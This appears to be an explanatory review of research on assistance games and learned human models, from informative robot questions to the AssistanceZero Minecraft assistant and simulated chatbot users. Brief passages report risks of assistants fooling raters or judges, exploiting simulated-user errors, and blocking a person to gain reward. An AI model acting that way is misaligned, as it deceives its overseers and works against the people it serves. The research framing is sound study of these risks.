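The most informative question for the robot can mislead the person about what the robot already knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It might ask a person to choose between a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't. The robot will learn about height from her answer, but she will probably conclude that it hasn't learned to stack, and may waste her next demonstration on stacking.

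In a better question, both paths stack the dishes and only the height differs. Habibian and colleagues have the robot choose the question that maximises

gain(Q) + λ · b_H(z*)

where z* summarises what the robot has learned and b_H(z*) is its estimate of how strongly she will believe this after seeing the question. The number λ sets how much the robot values keeping her informed. To estimate her belief, the robot assumes that she will take a feature that differs between the paths as one it is unsure of, and a feature that stays the same as one it has learned.

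If her answers are consistent, each one leaves the robot with less to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero. The robot's later questions then mainly show her what it knows.

People seem to interpret questions this way. In an online study, 50 people watched videos of a robot's questions and correctly judged which preferences it was unsure of. The researchers had picked these questions to be as clear as possible, so the study doesn't show how people interpret ordinary ones. In further simulations and experiments with people, questions chosen only for information revealed no more about the robot's progress than random questions did. The combined rule kept the person better informed, and the robot learned just as quickly.

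### How teacher and robot adapt to each other

Once a person can see what the robot has learned, she changes how she teaches, which changes the lessons the robot learns from. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of this process and classifies them by how often the robot updated what it knew and how often it appeared to the teacher to update.

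Some robots learned only after the teacher had given all the demonstrations. People teaching these robots tended to give repetitive demonstrations because they couldn't see which ones had helped. In one study, collecting all the demonstrations first took longer and was more work for the teacher than having the robot request examples as it learned.

When the robot updated between attempts, the teacher and the robot could adapt to each other. For example, teachers simplified their demonstrations as the robot succeeded, or came to prefer a particular kind of feedback. Some novices also learned more about the task while teaching it. In three of the studies, the robot learned continuously as it did the task, and the teacher gave feedback at particular moments.

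Teachers also exaggerated their actions and changed their timing in response to scripted movements and glances from robots that weren't learning at all. Such adaptation could mislead a robot that does learn. If the robot glances at the laptop as the cup goes past, its teacher may assume that it has understood and stop taking care to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot may then conclude from her later demonstrations that she doesn't mind coffee near her laptop. To avoid this mistake, the robot would have to consider what its own behaviour had led her to believe.

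The review is better evidence that such adaptation happens than of how much it helps. Dallas and colleagues took the 20 studies from one article's reference list and call their analysis preliminary. The studies also used different robots, tasks and learning methods, so differences in their results may be unrelated to how often the robot updated.

More feedback doesn't necessarily improve teaching. Sun and colleagues, whose headset cues taught novices to give consistent demonstrations, gave ten other novices general warnings about speed, collisions and the arm's reach while they recorded theirs. Robots that learned from this group lifted a block 20% of the time, compared with 75% for robots that learned from people who had done the tailored practice, even though those people recorded their demonstrations without help. A robot can also ask questions too often. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020),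 in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, describe earlier robot experiments in which constant questions made people less aware of what was happening around them.

### Whether asking changes the answer

A robot that helps a person teach it may also influence the preferences it is trying to learn. If it says it is unsure about the laptop, for example, the person may give the laptop more importance than she otherwise would. Neither of Merker and colleagues' experiments could detect this influence, because the experimenters told participants what to want and measured success by those goals.

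In their simulations, directing a person's attention had one drawback. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, naming it helped for the first few questions, but the reward then declined. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so her answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. Some real participants had this difficulty too. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing herself. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot broaden its requests as it learns.

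The wording of a question matters too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one clip shows the van collecting a coin on a detour, and another shows it driving straight towards its destination. The van earns more points in the first clip but makes better decisions in the second. The robot will infer the wrong rewards if it assumes that a person judges by points when she judges by decisions.

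The researchers tried to prevent such mismatches by changing the question, with nine people answering each version. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred shifted answers slightly but significantly towards points earned. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a follow-up with ten people per version, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up led them to judge its decisions instead. All the participants had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the wording changed how they expressed their preferences, not what they wanted. Used carefully, such wording could make a person's answers fit the robot's model of how people choose.

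Showing people what the robot has learned so far may also bias their teaching. Ghai and colleagues found that when a learning program explained its judgement while asking for a label, people gave richer feedback and could better judge how far to trust the program, but they were also drawn towards its answer. A robot might influence people in the same way if it shows how it would carry the cup before asking for a demonstration.

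Some people may not have a settled preference before the robot asks. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. Four times each, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not report the switch 91% of the time, and some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected reply.

They may still have had a preference but forgotten which reply was which, since they could no longer see both. They also had little at stake, whereas they would presumably notice if a robot carried coffee over their laptop after they had asked it not to. But a robot that learns from choices between similar paths could easily mistake a passing judgement for a lasting preference. Wu recommends checking people's choices for consistency and asking them to state their criteria before they choose.

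## Learning to interpret people in large tasks

Designers usually write the human model as a formula, whether it describes a literal human, a pedagogic one or a mixture. They can instead record what people do, train a neural network to predict it, and then train the robot with that network as its partner. The robot learns a best response to the recorded behaviour. Designers don't have to decide in advance whether people teach, because the network can learn to predict any teaching in the recordings.

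Laidlaw and colleagues used this approach in their Minecraft game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

### A plan that only the person can see

A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the plan, which comes from a collection of houses that people designed for an earlier project. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, and they communicate only through these actions. An action that brings the building one step closer to the plan earns 1, and an action that takes it one step further away loses 1.

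Suppose the assistant believes with probability p that a stone block belongs in a certain empty location. Placing the block is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should place it only if p is above 1/2. An assistant that has just started training knows almost nothing about the plan. If one in ten of its guesses is right, each block it places loses 0.8 on average.

This helps to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning barely worked. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy towards whatever has earned more reward. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, the clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks lost reward, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward was also a very noisy signal, because it depended on the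 person's actions too and even a sensible guess was sometimes wrong. PPO had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from this one signal.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The network has a memory of the game so far and produces four outputs:

| Output | What it estimates |
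| --- | --- |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each location in the plan |
| Human action | What the person will do next |
| Policy | Which actions the assistant should consider |
| Value | How much reward the rest of the game will bring |

The goal output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ plans manageable. The reward for placing or breaking a block depends only on what the plan has at that location, so the assistant needs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for every complete house. During training the program has access to the real plan, so it can correct these predictions directly.

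To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each step of a simulation, it picks the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of the simulations that tried a, and π is the policy output. N(h) is the number of simulated choices made at this point, and N(h, a) is the number of times a was chosen. The second term makes the search favor promising actions it has rarely tried, and c sets the strength of this effect. The program then draws the person's next action from the human-action output, updates its prediction of the plan, and estimates the reward by averaging over that prediction.

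The search can therefore find that waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the next block is stone and otherwise expects wood. Placing stone now is worth 0.2. If seeing the person place the neighbouring block will make the assistant 95% sure of the right material, placing its own block after that will be worth 0.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses they had not seen in training. The person in these games was a network trained to imitate human players:

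| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best of many versions | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO version counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may get more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

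Without memory, the AssistanceZero assistant contributed nothing useful, presumably because it couldn't retain what it had learned about the plan. Search was essential only during training, and the finished network did just as well when it acted on its policy output alone.

### Choosing a human model

To find a good partner for training, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They compared eight human models, of which these four show the main differences. A lower prediction error (cross-entropy) is better:

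| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed in 5 minutes | In 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans ahead (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

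The models that only maximised reward built far too fast and predicted people badly, even though one of them included Boltzmann-style randomness. The network that imitated people predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The piKL method runs a tree search that starts from this network's suggestions, so it favours actions that are both useful and typical of people.

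Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-maximising models the worst. The imitating network predicted actions most accurately, slightly ahead of the piKL model, but did not produce the best assistant. Milli and Dragan had found a similar difference between how well a model predicts behaviour and how well it infers reward.

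### Sixteen people and their houses

Sixteen people then played with the assistant trained on the piKL model. Each person built the same house five times, starting with a practice game. In the other four games, whose order varied between people, they built it once alone, once with this assistant, once with an expert human helper, and once with an assistant trained mainly by imitation. Nobody knew which assistant they had.

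People needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant.

The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line, and then learned to copy the expert helper. It reduced the simulated piKL builder's work only from 245 actions to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. But the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded games of the expert to copy, whereas the AssistanceZero assistant could practise in as many simulated games as its designers could run. The comparison shows that practising with a human model is a good use of a few recordings, but not how well imitation would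 do with many more.

### What one broken block tells the assistant

The assistant's responses to corrections impressed participants. In one example, the assistant has built the walls too high, so the person breaks one block and the assistant removes the others at that height. Laidlaw and colleagues list "understanding pragmatic communication" among the behaviours that emerged from training, but a literal robot could respond to the correction in the same way.

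Suppose the assistant has learned from other houses that walls are usually level. When the person breaks a block in the top row, the assistant might think there is an 80% chance that she wants the whole row removed and a 20% chance that she only wants a gap there. Removing another block is then worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 on average. This inference requires only that the person breaks wrong blocks because they are wrong, and that the assistant knows something about houses.

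What she does next would be a better test. Suppose she breaks one block and walks away. Someone building alone who wanted the whole row gone would probably keep going, and might walk away only one time in ten. Someone who expected the assistant to understand might do so nine times in ten. If she only wanted a gap, she would always walk away. The assistant's belief that the whole row should go then becomes:

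| What the assistant expects of someone who wants the row gone | Belief after she walks away | Average value of removing another block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She will usually finish the job herself | 29% | −0.43 |
| She will usually leave the rest to the assistant | 78% | 0.57 |

Only the second assistant treats the broken block as a message. It could have learned to do so from recordings in which people left work to a helper, without representing her intentions. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, by contrast, the pragmatic robot explicitly works out what the person would have done if she had wanted the other shape. The Minecraft assistant plays equally well without searching, so it probably responds to corrections using a learned association. The association may still be the right one, since a best response to people who teach has to interpret their teaching correctly. The study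 didn't test whether this assistant had learned the right association.

### The person's estimate of the robot's belief

She should walk away only if she thinks the assistant has understood, so she needs to estimate its belief. Fisac and colleagues assumed that she knows this belief or can infer it. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models how she might infer it.

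The simulated person keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. After each turn, she updates every guess as the robot would update its own belief, then gives more weight to guesses that would explain what the robot did. If it fetches spinach, for example, she gives more weight to guesses in which it expects to make salad. She chooses her next action by the Boltzmann rule, using her estimate in place of the robot's real belief. The robot plans as if her estimate already matched its belief, even before the two agree.

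In simulations of grids and of kitchens with up to ten recipes, this robot learned the person's preferences better than three other robots, including one that allowed for her mistakes but not for her estimate of its belief. But a person can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about what she wants, as Li and colleagues found when they varied her rationality coefficient, β. Her estimate matched the robot's belief after about 80 steps when β was 10 and 140 when it was 5, yet the robot ended up more certain of her true preference when β was 5. Li and colleagues suggest that very rational people take fewer instructive actions.

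The experiments included no real people, and few cooks would have the patience for 80 rounds of signals about one recipe. But the method represents the person's uncertainty explicitly, which the Minecraft human model doesn't.

### True goals instead of human ratings

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant to give responses that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward an assistant for only seeming helpful. For example, if raters saw only the front of a Minecraft house, an assistant could please them without building the back. In the assistance game, every missing block lowers the assistant's reward, even if nobody notices it.

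Their other objection is that RLHF usually compares single replies. A clarifying question may look less helpful than a confident answer, because its benefit comes later. An assistance game counts reward over the whole interaction, so it includes that benefit.

The Minecraft experiments didn't test these arguments about incentives. Laidlaw and colleagues had no RLHF assistant to compare with, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up. The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, since the training program has the true plan and can count the blocks.

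One proposal for training a chatbot is to use written task descriptions as goals. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant could still get reward by fooling the judge, but not by fooling the simulated user, so this would weaken the incentive to deceive without removing it.

### Assistants that work through language

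In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement, in which the judges knew what the user wanted but the assistant didn't. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model prompted to act as the user, and another was trained on what people typed in a large collection of real chats.

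In one study, 283 people doing writing tasks compared the assistants' replies side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the learned model won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the role-play-trained assistant. In automated tests, using a larger learned model improved the assistant, but using a larger role-playing model didn't.

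Language models seem to make poor stand-ins for users because they are too cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that the same agent completed 63.6% of a benchmark's tasks with real users and 82–84% when leading language models played the users. They trained a more realistic simulated user on human conversations, including people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it in 13 awkward habits, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing it. Agents trained with this simulated user did better with nine unfamiliar users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, though all nine were simulated.

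An assistant can also use a human model while it works. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a conversational assistance game in which goals and many of the actions are sentences. They argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to it. Their assistant uses a language model to suggest several things the user might want and judge how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how the user would reply to a question or an action, and asks a question only if asking leads to more net reward.

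Whether the assistant should ask a question before answering depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right 60% of the time, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the answer is final, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should guess.

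In a simulated household, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test, only this method needed less clarification in total when users could correct its mistakes than when its answers were final. Other methods asked more questions even though a correction would have been enough. All the users were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

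Physical robots already infer real people's hidden goals, though in much smaller tasks than building a house. In *Assistron* (2026), a person uses speech and a joystick to have a robot rearrange objects to match a picture that the robot can't see. The robot's help halved the time she spent actively controlling it, compared with using the joystick alone. The robot in *Learning to Assist* (2026) has to recognise whether a person is about to attach the seat or the back of a small chair, so that it can hand over the right bolts and tool. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a robot inferred people's goals as they steered it. Eleven of the 12 people preferred this to direct control and two other forms of assistance. Some complained that one of the other forms kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.

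### When people change because the robot has changed

A human model learned from recordings describes how people behaved with the partners they had. The Minecraft players built alone or with a human expert, never with the AI assistant. Once a player learns that the assistant will clear a whole row after she breaks one block, she may break one block and walk away. An assistant that learned from people who finished the job themselves would conclude that she wanted only that block removed.

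As in the paperclip game, a robot that responds well to people's usual behaviour gives them a reason to change it.

Memory helps with part of this problem. A human model with memory can represent a mixture of people with different habits, and an assistant with memory can work out during a game which kind of person it is working with. But during training the assistant can learn to recognise only the habits that the human model reproduces.

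Suh and colleagues describe the same problem in chatbots. As the assistant changes during training, it leads conversations into situations that the simulated user's data didn't cover. The simulated user may then behave unrealistically, and the assistant may learn to exploit its errors. One remedy is to start each simulation from a real conversation and continue it for only a few turns, but the assistant may then never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes much later.

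Another remedy is to keep learning after deployment. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the assistant can track changes in the person's plan because it sees the reward after every round. A Minecraft assistant playing with a real person doesn't see the reward, so it would have to judge from her corrections whether it was still interpreting her correctly.

Designers could also record people using the new assistant, retrain the human model on that data, and then retrain the assistant. This would require collecting human data again, and people may change their behavior again with the next version. Laidlaw, Suh, Phan and their respective colleagues all trained their final assistants with a fixed human model, so their results can't show whether people's behavior and the assistant's would stabilize over repeated rounds of retraining.
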